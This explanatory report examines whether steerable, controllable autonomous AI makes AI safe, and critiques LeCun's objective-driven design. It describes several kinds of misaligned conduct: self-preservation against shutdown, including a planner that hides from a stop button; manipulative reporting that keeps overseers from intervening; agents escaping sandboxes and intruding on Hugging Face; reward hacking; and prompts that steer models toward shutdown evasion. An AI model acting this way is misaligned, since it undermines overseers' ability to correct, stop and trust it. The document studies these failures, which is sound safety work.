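# Controllable and Steerable Autonomous AI as a Research Goal, and Whether It Makes AI Safe

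## What it means for an autonomous AI to be steerable and controllable

Autonomous AI systems, which the software industry calls agents, choose and carry out sequences of actions toward a goal without a person approving each step. Companies use them to write code, deal with customers and do back-office work. Because agents act instead of just producing text, their errors can cost money or hurt people before anyone has read their output. Some researchers propose to deal with this risk by building autonomous AI that people can direct and stop at will. The best-known proposal comes from Yann LeCun, a founder of deep learning. His "objective-driven AI" would act only by searching for plans that do well on the objectives people give it. Critics answer that his proposal leaves the hard part of the safety problem unsolved.

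In this report, *steerability* is how reliably people can change what a system pursues and how it behaves. *Controllability* is whether people can limit, interrupt, override or correct a system while it runs, whatever it is pursuing. Some sources combine the two. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), for instance, uses "human controllability" to cover directing, overseeing, intervening and overriding. Steerability and controllability both differ from capability, which is what a system can do. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) measures steerability separately from capability because it shouldn't be assumed that systems get harder to steer as they get more capable.

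### A hospital's purchasing agent

Suppose a hospital hands its purchasing to an agent. The agent monitors the stockrooms, asks suppliers for prices, places orders and pays invoices, and it starts helper agents for large jobs. On Monday the purchasing manager tells it to keep every ward supplied two weeks ahead at the lowest price. The hospital might now want to do at least four different things to this agent, and an agent can respond well to one of them and very badly to another.

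Most people picture control as setting the goal in advance. The agent passes if it does pursue two weeks of supplies at the lowest price. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of control on this idea. It defines being in control as being able to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and then to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it will happen anyway. The paper adds that whoever is in control must also be able to *reset* goals, and that this ability can fail separately.

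An agent can pursue its original goal well but handle a change to that goal badly. Suppose a manager tells a purchasing agent on Wednesday to switch glove brands because the manufacturer has recalled the current one. The agent switches, but two helper agents it started on Monday never get the message and keep buying the recalled gloves. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) defines steerability, for agents that write software, as the ability to expose and respond to human control signals throughout a task. Exposing them is the harder part, because the agent has to recognize when alternatives or commitments come up and show them to the user while the choice is still open. If a purchasing agent asks for comments only after signing a three-year contract, the manager can no longer influence the decision. According to the paper, current coding agents support this kind of steering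 only weakly, and researchers lack a principled way for an agent to find these moments.

Interventions also vary in scale, and *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) sorts them into levels. A user may hold back one order until a storm has passed, control the details manually for a while, or change the rules for some future period while considering the side effects on other processes. An agent might allow small interventions but have no mechanism for larger ones.

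Limits on means hold whatever the agent's goal is. The hospital can cap each order at $50,000, restrict the agent to approved suppliers and give it no login to patient records. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. It comes first among ten principles for managing agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, with Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers. An agent can respect every such limit and still order large quantities of gloves in the wrong size.

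The last requirement is that people can stop the agent. The *Singapore Consensus* calls for operators to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse what an agent does, at any point, through mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. These mechanisms therefore have to sit outside the agent's reasoning. Reversal is included because halting an agent does not cancel the orders it has already placed. Stopping an agent can also do damage. If it cancels the hospital's old saline contract at two o'clock and plans to sign the new one at three, stopping it at half past two leaves the hospital without a saline contract. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to come to a halt "in a safe state", but *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that legal instruments rarely specify what a safe state is or who may order the halt.

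Perez, a law professor, argues that a stop is more an institution than a button. It requires something that people can interrupt, someone with the authority to do so, evidence that justifies it, and a rule about whose knowledge counts. An accident without AI illustrates this. In February 2026, a man lay caught in an escalator at a station near Boston while riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Nobody pressed the marked stop button, and he later died. In a hospital using an AI agent, the night nurse who sees the wrong drug arriving may have no authority over the agent, while the manager who does is asleep. Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly eighty percent of the 1,213 that remained after screening. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing piece was mostly technical for agents, and mostly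 legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms. An incident report can leave out a stop that did take place, so these figures are uncertain, but they are evidence against the idea that a stop button is enough. Stopping an agent at one point may also leave its activity running elsewhere.

### Control in the engineer's sense

Engineers have a much older and stricter notion of control. In a textbook formulation that Chin and colleagues quote, the aim is to make some output *y* behave in a desired way by manipulating some input *u*. In a thermostat, for example, a sensor reads the temperature, a controller compares it with the setting, and an actuator turns the heating up or down. The sensor then reads the new temperature, and this return of the output to the controller is called feedback. The *state* of a system is what one must know about it now to work out what it will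 do next. A state is *reachable* if some permitted sequence of inputs leads to it. A room temperature of 200 degrees, for example, is not reachable with a domestic radiator at any setting.

Safety engineers apply the same idea to whole organizations. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) describe safety as keeping a process within set constraints. An accident is then a failure of control, which can happen even when no part has broken. For example, if the manager's stock report runs four days late, the manager corrects last week's shortage, and the wards run out even though the agent follows the correction faithfully. Their method is good at finding faults of this kind, but they acknowledge that it does not address alignment.

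*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) applies control theory to AI models themselves. Developers usually change a model's behavior by retraining it, but no training procedure can cover every situation the model will meet. The paper therefore proposes monitoring and correcting the model while it runs, much as engineers learned to control jet engines without a complete theory of them. It treats a generative model, the kind that produces text, images or robot movements, as four nested loops. The model mixes information across the pieces of its input (the *token axis*), passes the result through a stack of layers (the *depth axis*), and repeats this process to build up an answer (the *generation axis*), which a language model usually does one word fragment at a time. The answer then goes out into the world, and the world's response comes back as new input (the *interaction axis*). Each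 step of an outer loop requires the loops inside it to run to completion.

An inner loop on the depth axis uses a simple sensor, ζ = w·h + b, fitted to the model's internal activations *h* to measure a feature such as how negative the tone is. If the reading rises above an upper limit *m*, the controller adds u = (m − ζ)·w/‖w‖² to the activations, which is the smallest change that brings the reading back to *m*. Otherwise it does nothing. Amo Alonso and Pavone report that a controller of this type made a language model's text less negative while keeping it natural, and slowed down a simulated robot that still completed its tasks.

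For an agent, though, it is the outermost loop that matters, and there the equations describe a much weaker position:

aₙ = Φ(cₙ),  cₙ₊₁ = ψ(cₙ, aₙ, ιₙ),  ζₙ = Γ(aₙ)

In the hospital, cₙ is everything the agent has in view at step *n* (stock levels, prices, earlier messages), and Φ is the model, which turns cₙ into an action aₙ, such as an order. The manager can add an intervention ιₙ, such as a new instruction. ψ is the rest of the world, including the suppliers and the warehouse, and it combines the order and the instruction into the next context. ζₙ is what the manager sees, perhaps a line in a purchase log. The manager has no model of ψ and cannot read or change its internal workings, which is why Amo Alonso and Pavone call this axis "the hardest of the four to govern". They compare control at this level to a brake pedal and think it should be the last line of defense, because the inner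 loops have already finished by the time anyone uses it.

A prior question is whether the behavior people want is reachable at all. One can estimate this by running many conversations with different interventions and recording the model's outputs. If one sorts outputs into Q cells and accepts a chance δ of error, then max(Q, log(δ/Q)/log(1 − ε)) conversations suffice at precision ε. With ten cells, and with δ and ε both at 0.05, 104 conversations are enough. One such test used five turns of plain feedback to adjust the formality of text from Gemma3-4B, a small Google model. The range reachable from at least nine in ten starting points covered barely half of the possible outputs. The guarantee applies only to the interventions that the experimenters sampled, and a better instruction might have extended that range. Still, if five rounds of correction cannot reliably set how formal a paragraph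 is, it would be rash to assume that a manager's messages can make a purchasing agent do whatever the hospital needs.

A more basic limit is that every controller here keeps a chosen quantity within chosen bounds. One can label and measure tone and speed, but nobody has a sensor for whether a purchase is good for the patients.

### Alignment and corrigibility

*Alignment* is the match between what a system is actually trying to do and what people want it to do. It differs from control, and a system can have either one without the other. A purchasing agent that pursues exactly the hospital's goals, but that no one can switch off, is aligned and uncontrollable. An agent whose training has left it pursuing supplier discounts for their own sake is misaligned, but a tight budget and a short catalog may keep it harmless for years. The *Singapore Consensus* acknowledges that its recommended controls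 address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but not agents that work as engineered and effectively pursue the wrong goals.

A *corrigible* agent accepts correction and shutdown and does not work to prevent them. Corrigibility is a property of the agent itself, whereas controllability can come from external measures such as locks and passwords. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), which formally defines one version of corrigibility, describes a corrigible agent as one that follows a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them. The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the purchasing agent stops promptly whenever the manager tells it to, but writes its weekly reports so that the manager never sees a reason to stop it. It would pass any test of the stop button, but it would not be corrigible because its reports inappropriately influence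 the manager's instructions.

The standard reason to expect an agent to resist correction is *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of very different goals to make the same means useful. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes up Nick Bostrom's definition, on which a means is convergent if having it raises the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such means. For example, an agent that buys gloves for the wards can't keep them supplied if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it doesn't fear death. A bigger budget and more logins would also help it. But an agent may not be likely to pursue a means just because it is useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would serve many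 of his goals, but he doesn't rob banks because he has other goals as well. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about shutdown. Avoiding it may serve one of an agent's goals but not the whole set, so we can't infer that the agent will resist without knowing all its goals and how much weight each has. Tarsney takes a position between these views. He thinks the thesis has some truth in it but often predicts little unless we know the agent's goals, because there may be no fact about which of its options gives it more power. It predicts more for agents with a real chance at near-absolute power. The argument therefore gives a reason to check whether an agent resists shutdown, but falls well short of showing that it will.

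### Four risks

"Safe" also needs defining, because a proposal can address one danger while leaving another unchanged or making it worse. Four dangers matter for what follows.

An AI may pursue ends that nobody intended. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power, for instance by resisting shutdown or acquiring resources without permission, and neither its user nor its designer meant it to. *Loss of control* occurs when an AI pursues unintended ends and people can no longer stop or redirect it. Perez recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal security test got around the barriers meant to isolate them from one another and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without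 knowing whose it was, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The agents did at scale what nobody had asked for, but people stopped them, so this was not a loss of control in the full sense.

An instruction may be badly specified, so that the agent does what the words or the reward called for but not what was intended. Thorstad cites an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head. Similarly, a purchasing agent told to minimize *recorded* shortages could simply stop recording them. Thorstad doubts that modern language models would be so obtuse, and reports that GPT-4o, asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is some evidence that the model understands the instruction, but weaker evidence of what an agent will do with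 a budget and a target. Making an agent more obedient does not solve this problem, because a more obedient agent carries out the faulty instruction more thoroughly. Being able to correct the agent midway does help, provided that somebody notices the problem in time.

A perfectly steerable agent would do harm if told to, such as when a corrupt manager tells it to favor a cousin's firm. Hoscilowicz separates authorized steerability, the ease with which builders and legitimate users can get the behavior they intend, from unauthorized steerability, the ease with which attackers can get behavior that is off limits. In his experiment the two look alike. He gave Qwen3 models, which anyone can download, 76 written scenarios designed to bring out behavior such as evading shutdown or copying themselves. With a short added text that urged the model to finish its task without interruption, the 30-billion-parameter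 Instruct version proposed or endorsed such behavior in 81.69% of its usable answers. With a short text that demanded openness and compliance with human overrides, the figure was 2.82%. The test is small, another model did the scoring, and written answers are not actions, but these limits probably don't explain a gap of 79 points. The results suggest that anyone who can write a prompt can move the model in either direction.

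Lastly, people may gradually hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back, even if no one does anything wrong. For example, after three years the hospital has let its buyers go, and nobody remembers which supplier delivers on Sundays. The stop button still works, but pressing it would close the operating theaters. Chin and colleagues stress that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, through lost skills or the sheer volume of disturbance. Barrett and colleagues describe a passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Early signs are visible in ordinary use. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, developers of agents report that people who must approve one action after another start to approve without looking. However, it also cites data from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, suggesting that experienced users interrupt their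 agents more often even as they approve more automatically.

### What would count as solving the problem

The hospital could avoid all these risks by never switching the agent on, but it would then get no help from it. Any fair standard therefore has to count the benefits lost by not using AI. Carlsmith includes these benefits in his definition of solving the alignment problem. His definition concerns superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task. People have solved the problem if they build superintelligent agents, become able to draw out their main useful abilities safely, and achieve both *safety* and *benefits*. *Safety* here means only avoiding a scenario in which rogue AIs end up as the dominant actors on the planet. *Benefits* means gaining access to the main good things such AI could do.

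He calls safety without Benefits "costly non-failure", as when the hospital keeps its agent unplugged. If people build the agents and stay safe but can trust them only with a narrow range of tasks, as when the hospital lets its agent order only gloves, he says they have "handled" the problem rather than solved it.

The definition favors advocates of steerable AI in one respect, because it requires only that people can safely get the work out of an AI. The AI need not fully share human values or even have good motives, so restrictions on what it can do may contribute as much as its goals do. A design that kept agents reliably steerable and stoppable could in principle qualify, if it also left them useful.

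But the definition covers only part of the list of risks. Carlsmith does not count it as rogue behavior when an AI seeks power because its user told it to. A dictator's AI general that conquers a neighboring country on orders has not gone rogue, though it would have if it refused to hand back the army. He also does not count a voluntary transfer of power to AIs as a loss of control, but he warns that AIs already running the police or computer security could go rogue more easily later. Even Benefits requires only that *some* people could put the AI to good use, so a totalitarian regime that commanded superintelligent AI and used it mainly for bad ends could fully meet the definition.

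## LeCun's proposal for an AI that can only pursue the objectives it is given

Yann LeCun believes that powerful AI can be both useful and safe if people build it so that it can only pursue the objectives they give it. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's counterpart to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He is the only one of the three who does not worry deeply about the risks of AI, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

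LeCun set out his design in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. In it he asks mainly how machines could learn as efficiently as animals and people do, and mentions safety guardrails only in passing. Two years later, he gave a lecture at Harvard whose subtitle mentioned safety. In the slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he kept the architecture and added the claim that machines built this way would be controllable and safe by design, whereas language models depend on fine-tuning, the extra training that adjusts a finished model's behavior.

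### Six modules

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example also has a robot that carries crates of saline across a storeroom where people work. In LeCun's design, it would consist of six modules. *Perception* estimates the state of the room from the camera image, such as where the robot, the crate and the nearest worker are. The *world model* predicts the state that would follow a given action. The *cost* module takes a state, real or predicted, and returns a single number, which LeCun calls energy and describes as the agent's discomfort. The *actor* proposes sequences of actions and looks for one with a low total cost. *Short-term memory* stores states with their costs, and the *configurator* sets up the other modules for the task.

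Whatever drives the robot's behavior sits in the cost module. LeCun writes the cost of a state *s* as a weighted sum:

C(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The ICᵢ are intrinsic costs, which the builders write and later training does not change. A robot's intrinsic cost might rise when its battery runs low or something presses too hard on its arm. LeCun would also include curiosity and social drives, such as finding human pain unpleasant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) adds a cost for violating hard-coded behavioral constraints. The TCⱼ make up the *critic*, a trained network that estimates future intrinsic cost so that the robot need not simulate every plan to its end. The configurator sets the weights *u* and *v*, and can change them to switch the robot from one subgoal to another.

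This arrangement appeals to anyone who wants a steerable machine. The programmer can specify just the objective, such as "crate at the loading door", instead of writing out each movement and having to foresee every obstacle. The robot can then find a new route if a trolley blocks the old one. People can also give it a different objective without retraining it.

The world model is the hardest part to build, and LeCun proposes building it with a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A system that tries to predict the next frame of a video pixel by pixel fails because most of the detail is unpredictable. A JEPA condenses the scene into an abstract representation and predicts only how that representation will change. Meta AI gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate the other cars but not the position of every leaf on the trees. The cost module uses the same representation,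 so a guardrail can respond only to what that representation includes. If training discards the sudden movements of a worker's arm because they are hard to predict, no guardrail can respond to them.

### The planning loop

When the robot plans, it goes through seven steps:

1. Perception turns the camera image *x* into a state, s[0] = Enc(x), and the cost module scores it.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0] to a[T−1].
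3. The world model predicts where they lead, one step at a time: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). Each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction.
4. The cost module scores the predicted states and adds up the scores.
5. The actor alters the sequence to lower the total, and steps 2 to 5 repeat until it finds a sequence with a low cost.
6. The robot carries out the first action, or the first few, and then begins again with a fresh image.
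7. Memory stores the states and their costs, which later serve to train the critic.

In 2022 LeCun summed one cost over all the predicted states. In the Harvard slides he separates the task from the guardrails. The task cost reads only the final state, because it doesn't matter how the crate gets to the door. The guardrail costs read every state on the way, because a collision halfway counts even if the crate arrives. With K for the task cost, Gₖ for the guardrails and wₖ for their weights, the robot looks for the actions that

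minimize K(s[T]) + Σₜ Σₖ wₖ Gₖ(s[t])

Control engineers have planned this way for decades and call it model-predictive control. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) explains that the main novelty is that the machine learns its world model instead of getting it from an engineer. The paper also contrasts the design with reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries things out and learns from the rewards. A car that learns by trial and error may have to skid many times before it slows down for bends, whereas a car with a good world model can predict the skid and reject the action that would cause it. This is the best safety argument for the architecture. LeCun made it in an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, where he argued that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions and that this might make them dangerous (Brown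 University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

Longer tasks require planning at several levels. In LeCun's example of a trip from New York University to Paris, a high-level planner picks "reach the airport" as a subgoal, a lower one picks "grab a taxi", and the lowest plans the walk down to the street. Guardrails apply at each level. Because the world is uncertain, the world model also has to predict several possible outcomes of the same action. If each step can turn out in four ways, ten steps have about a million possible courses, and the planner can examine only some of them. It can then choose the plan with the best average outcome or the one with the best worst-case outcome, and this choice can greatly change how a worker is treated.

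The promise that every action has passed the guardrails does not fully hold in the 2022 design. Because planning is slow, LeCun also gives the agent a reactive mode, which he compares to the fast, intuitive thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1. In this mode, a neural network chooses an action directly from the perceived state, without using the world model or the cost function. The network is trained to imitate plans produced by the full search, so it should learn their caution too. But nothing checks its actions before it takes them, and in an unfamiliar situation they may be wrong. A machine that acted *only* by minimizing its objectives would have to give up this mode or check its output.

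### Two routes past a worker

Suppose the robot has found two plans. Plan A takes 20 seconds and passes 0.3 meters from a worker. Plan B takes 30 seconds and keeps 1.5 meters away. The task cost is the time on the clock when the crate arrives, and the guardrail charges for any distance short of one meter, measured at the closest approach:

cost = seconds + w × max(0, 1 − distance)

Plan A's total penalty is 20 + 0.7*w* and plan B's is 30, so the robot chooses B only if *w* exceeds about 14.3. It brushes past the worker when *w* is 10, because plan A's penalty is then 27, but takes the longer way round when *w* is 20 and that penalty rises to 34.

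Suppose the engineers set *w* to 20, test the robot for a month and are satisfied. Then a delivery of pallets narrows the storeroom, and the detour now takes 40 seconds. Plan A still has a cost of 34, so the robot chooses it and passes 0.3 meters from the worker. Nothing has malfunctioned. The guardrail only adds a penalty for coming close, and this time the penalty is smaller than the number of seconds saved. Because the penalty never rises above *w*, a 20-second plan that drives straight into the worker has a cost of at most 40, and the robot would choose it over any detour longer than 40 seconds.

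A higher weight on the penalty helps, but the robot will still come close to the worker if doing so benefits its task enough. LeCun's formula also adds up the penalty over every moment, which rewards the robot for rushing past. At double speed, it spends half as long within a meter of the worker and incurs half the penalty, although the worker would want it to slow down. The engineers could add a term for speed, but they would then have to weigh that term against the others.

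Under a strict constraint, the robot minimizes the seconds *subject to* keeping at least one meter away at every moment. This rules out plan A however long plan B takes. But if the worker walks up to within half a meter, every plan breaks the constraint from the start, including standing still, so the builders must have provided a fallback. The cost version can still rank moving away above the other options in that situation. Strict constraints also fit less easily into LeCun's preferred search method, which follows the slope of the cost toward better plans, because a strict limit has no slope to follow. He acknowledges that this method may fail where costs change abruptly, and that the planner would then need other kinds of search.

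LeCun's 2022 paper describes "cost terms that implement safety guardrails", and these terms are part of the weighted sum. He warns that adjusting the intrinsic costs in complex ways could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, and suggests that the configurator should adjust only their weights. In the storeroom example, though, a single weight below 14.3 is enough to make the guardrail useless. The Harvard slides describe guardrails as "immutable objective terms", but the machine still minimizes them along with the task cost, so it can still trade them off against that cost.

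LeCun changed his wording in August 2025, after Hinton proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts so that it would care for people even after it became more intelligent than they are. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own idea, which is to build AI systems that can only act toward objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails". TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes the post. Mathematicians use "subject to" for strict constraints. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, his examples of guardrails were subservience to humans, empathy, and many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. The knife rule could be a strict constraint, but it is harder to see how empathy could be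 one, because somebody would have to say exactly how much of it is enough.

LeCun's LinkedIn post is informal, and he may not have intended a change. Still, his promise that the machine can act *only* within its guardrails requires strict limits, and the mathematics he has set out merely penalizes the machine for crossing them.

### Why LeCun calls language models uncontrollable

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun objects that a pure language model does not search for an answer that meets an objective. It has no separate place where people can state what the answer must achieve. Developers influence its behavior by fine-tuning it on examples, but the number of possible questions is infinite, so there are always many rare ones it wasn't trained to answer. French Tech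 Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* reports that he called language models intrinsically unsafe in a 2026 podcast.

The Harvard slides also make a mathematical argument. Let *e* be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If *e* is 1 percent, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37 percent of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 4 times in 100,000. Cutting *e* to 0.1 percent only delays this decline, since an answer of 1,000 tokens is then correct 37 percent of the time and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. LeCun concludes that such models are "doomed" and not controllable, and that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

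The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every token carries the same independent risk of error, and real mistakes cluster. If answers are 100 tokens long, the average error rate is 1 percent, and all the errors fall in one answer out of a hundred, which is wrong from beginning to end, then 99 percent of the answers are correct, rather than the 37 percent expected with independent errors.

The formula also treats every mistake as final, but a model that detects a mistake can go back and repair it. If *e* is 0.1 percent and the model repairs 99 out of 100 mistakes, an answer of 10,000 tokens is correct about 90 percent of the time. Checking from outside helps even more. If a model finds a valid proof in 5 percent of its attempts, 100 independent attempts have an over 99 percent chance of producing at least one, which a program that reliably recognizes valid proofs can then pick out.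 LeCun told Manyika that programs and proofs can be checked, and that systems which generate many candidates and select the best are no longer pure language models. He considers this method a very primitive form of search.

By late 2026 the prediction had failed where such checks are available. The Harvard slides list reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools among the things language models are not good for. But in October 2026 LeCun told an audience in Seoul that AI could prove mathematical theorems and pass professional exams, while robots still struggled with chores that a ten-year-old can do untrained, as the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026). He has also granted that language models are superhuman at translation and some coding, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. A long proof is a hard test of his formula, because one unrepaired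 mistake can ruin it. A 20,000-token proof would come out right nine times in ten only if no more than about one token in 190,000 contained a fatal mistake that went uncorrected. LeCun can reply that search and checking *are* the major redesign he called for. That reply would save the formula, but we could no longer learn much from it about the systems people actually use.

Like a language model, LeCun's planner can accumulate small errors over a long plan, because its world model feeds each prediction into the next. His remedy is to carry out only the first few actions, observe the result and replan. An agent built on a language model can also read the result of each action before choosing the next, so if feedback keeps errors from compounding in his planner, it can do the same for a language model.

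None of this shows that language models are controllable. Programs can check proofs, but no program reliably checks whether people would accept an action. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents were competent enough to break into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had asked them to. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents and that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. That diagnosis fits poorly with his theory that language models fail by drifting away from their task. It fits better with the other half of his argument, that a task objective without a working guardrail leaves the machine free to use any means that serves the task.

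### What "safe by construction" covers

LeCun concludes in the Harvard slides that guardrail objectives can make AI systems "safe by construction". In a talk summarized in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he compared the risk to that of air travel, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe. The reasoning is that a cleverly worded prompt may get around a language model's training to refuse certain requests, whereas an objective-driven machine scores every plan against the same fixed guardrails, whatever the user writes. If a user asks the storeroom robot to hurry, the task objective changes, but the penalty for coming near people still counts toward each plan's score.

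LeCun's design guarantees only that the machine carries out, of the plans its search has examined, the one whose *predicted* states score lowest on its cost functions. That plan is safe if the cost functions measure the right things, with the right weights, and if the predictions are accurate. LeCun lists meeting both conditions among the problems to solve.

One entry is "learning cost modules". Engineers can write a formula for distance but can hardly write one for empathy, so the machine must learn some of its costs from examples. LeCun suggests watching how people behave and giving a low cost to what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. A robot could watch experienced porters and infer how much room to leave around a colleague. If the porters hurry past anyone who looks busy, it might also give that behavior a low cost. A learned guardrail can be wrong in the same ways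 as any other trained network, so it loses much of the advantage LeCun claims for costs fixed by hand. His critics go further and argue that nobody yet knows how to write or learn such objectives for a very capable machine.

LeCun also lists planning with inaccurate world models, which he explains as preventing bad plans in the parts of the space where the model is uncertain. Suppose a worker is kneeling behind a crate, but the robot's world model was trained on no such case and predicts empty floor there. Plan C passes through that spot, takes 18 seconds, and is predicted to come near nobody. Its predicted cost is 18, so the search ranks it above both A and B. Raising *w* to a million changes nothing, because the predicted penalty is zero. A strict constraint doesn't help either, since the plan appears to satisfy it. The search makes matters worse because it selects for low predicted costs,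 and a mistake that hides a danger lowers a plan's predicted cost.

The rest of the list concerns the mathematics of energy-based learning, JEPAs that represent uncertainty, planning under uncertainty, and exploration to improve the world model. In 2022 LeCun called the configurator the "most mysterious" part of his proposal, because he could not specify how it would break a complex task into subgoals. This is a serious gap for steerability, because in this design the configurator has to turn a person's instruction into costs and weights before the planner can use it.

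### Domination and laws

LeCun thinks the common fear that a superintelligent machine would want to rule mistakenly projects human nature onto machines. At a conference in India in February 2026, he said that humans desire to dominate because they are social animals, not because they are intelligent. Machines would have this desire only if people hardwired it into them, which he said people will of course not do, according to ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026). In the Harvard slides, he adds that even in humans, intelligence is not linked to the desire to dominate. He told Manyika that scientists will direct AI systems more capable than themselves, much as a professor may supervise students who are smarter.

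This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence by itself produces a lust for power, but it does not answer the argument from instrumental convergence, which says that a machine may resist people because resistance helps it complete an ordinary task. Suppose LeCun's planner assigns a penalty of 100 to an undelivered crate, and the world model predicts that a worker in the main aisle will press the robot's stop button. A plan through the aisle then has a penalty of 100. A plan that goes behind the shelves, out of the worker's sight, takes 45 seconds and has a penalty of 45. The search picks the shelves, although nobody has given the robot an objective to dominate or survive. A large enough penalty for avoiding people who might stop it would reverse the choice.

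LeCun does have such a cost in mind, since subservience to humans is among his guardrails. But then the machine's safety depends on that guardrail, and its lack of a drive to dominate contributes much less than he suggests. Builders would have to define subservience well enough to rule out hiding behind shelves, giving misleading reports, and any similar tactics the search might produce.

LeCun proposes finding the right definition by trial and error in closed test environments, and he thinks people already know how to do this. We design objectives for human and superhuman entities all the time, he writes in the slides, and "it's called law making". Presumably the superhuman entities are companies and states, which can do things that no individual can. The comparison supports him in one respect, because laws are never perfect, but people amend them after each failure, and they keep most companies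 from doing the worst things they could.

But laws work partly because courts interpret them, police enforce them, and most people have their own reasons not to kill their neighbors. A planner with a cost function has none of this unless somebody builds it. Laws also use both kinds of guardrail, fines and bans. A company that earns more from polluting a river than it would be fined may pay the fine, so the law also has bans, which courts can enforce by shutting a plant down. Legislatures can change laws, whereas LeCun wants the intrinsic costs to be immutable. That protects them from attackers and from drift, but it also makes a bad guardrail hard to correct once the machine is in use. If builders are to learn from trial and error, someone must be able to change the guardrails between trials, and the machine must not try to prevent it.

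### AMI Labs

LeCun is trying to build such systems at his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) recounts that he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion from backers including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. Oreskovic (2026) calls this the largest seed round, or first major funding, that a European company has ever raised, and reports that it valued AMI Labs at $3.5 billion before the new money.

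On its website, AMI Labs promises AI that understands the real world, has persistent memory, can reason and plan, and is "controllable and safe". It says its systems will predict the consequences of their actions and plan "subject to safety guardrails". The company names industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare as fields where reliability and safety matter, and says it will work with other researchers through open publications and open source. It does not explain there how it will write the guardrails, whether they will be penalties or strict limits, or how anyone will test them.

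The public research from LeCun and his colleagues deals mostly with the world model. The Harvard slides present V-JEPA, a model trained on video at Meta. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* notes that its successor, V-JEPA 2, followed in June 2025 with results on prediction and planning. LeCun said in July 2026 that V-JEPA models could already flag physically impossible events in a video, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. That is useful evidence that they learn some physics, but predicting what a worker will do next is much harder than recognizing an impossible event. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from his circle in late May 2026 supported the way JEPAs learn but also showed that current models remain brittle. Brittleness limits what the machine can do, and it is also a safety problem because the guardrails in LeCun's design check only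 what the world model predicts.

LeCun said at Brown that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path toward human-level intelligence.

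## The objection that nobody knows how to write those objectives

LeCun lists learning cost modules as one of several open problems, but Steven Byrnes, who works full time on how to give future AI systems good motives, thinks the safety of the whole design depends on it. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) does not dispute that such an architecture could produce powerful AI, and he grants that this AI might even be controllable and kind. But LeCun has not explained what code should go into the intrinsic cost, the fixed part of the cost module that supplies the agent's basic drives, and Byrnes thinks nobody else can explain it either.

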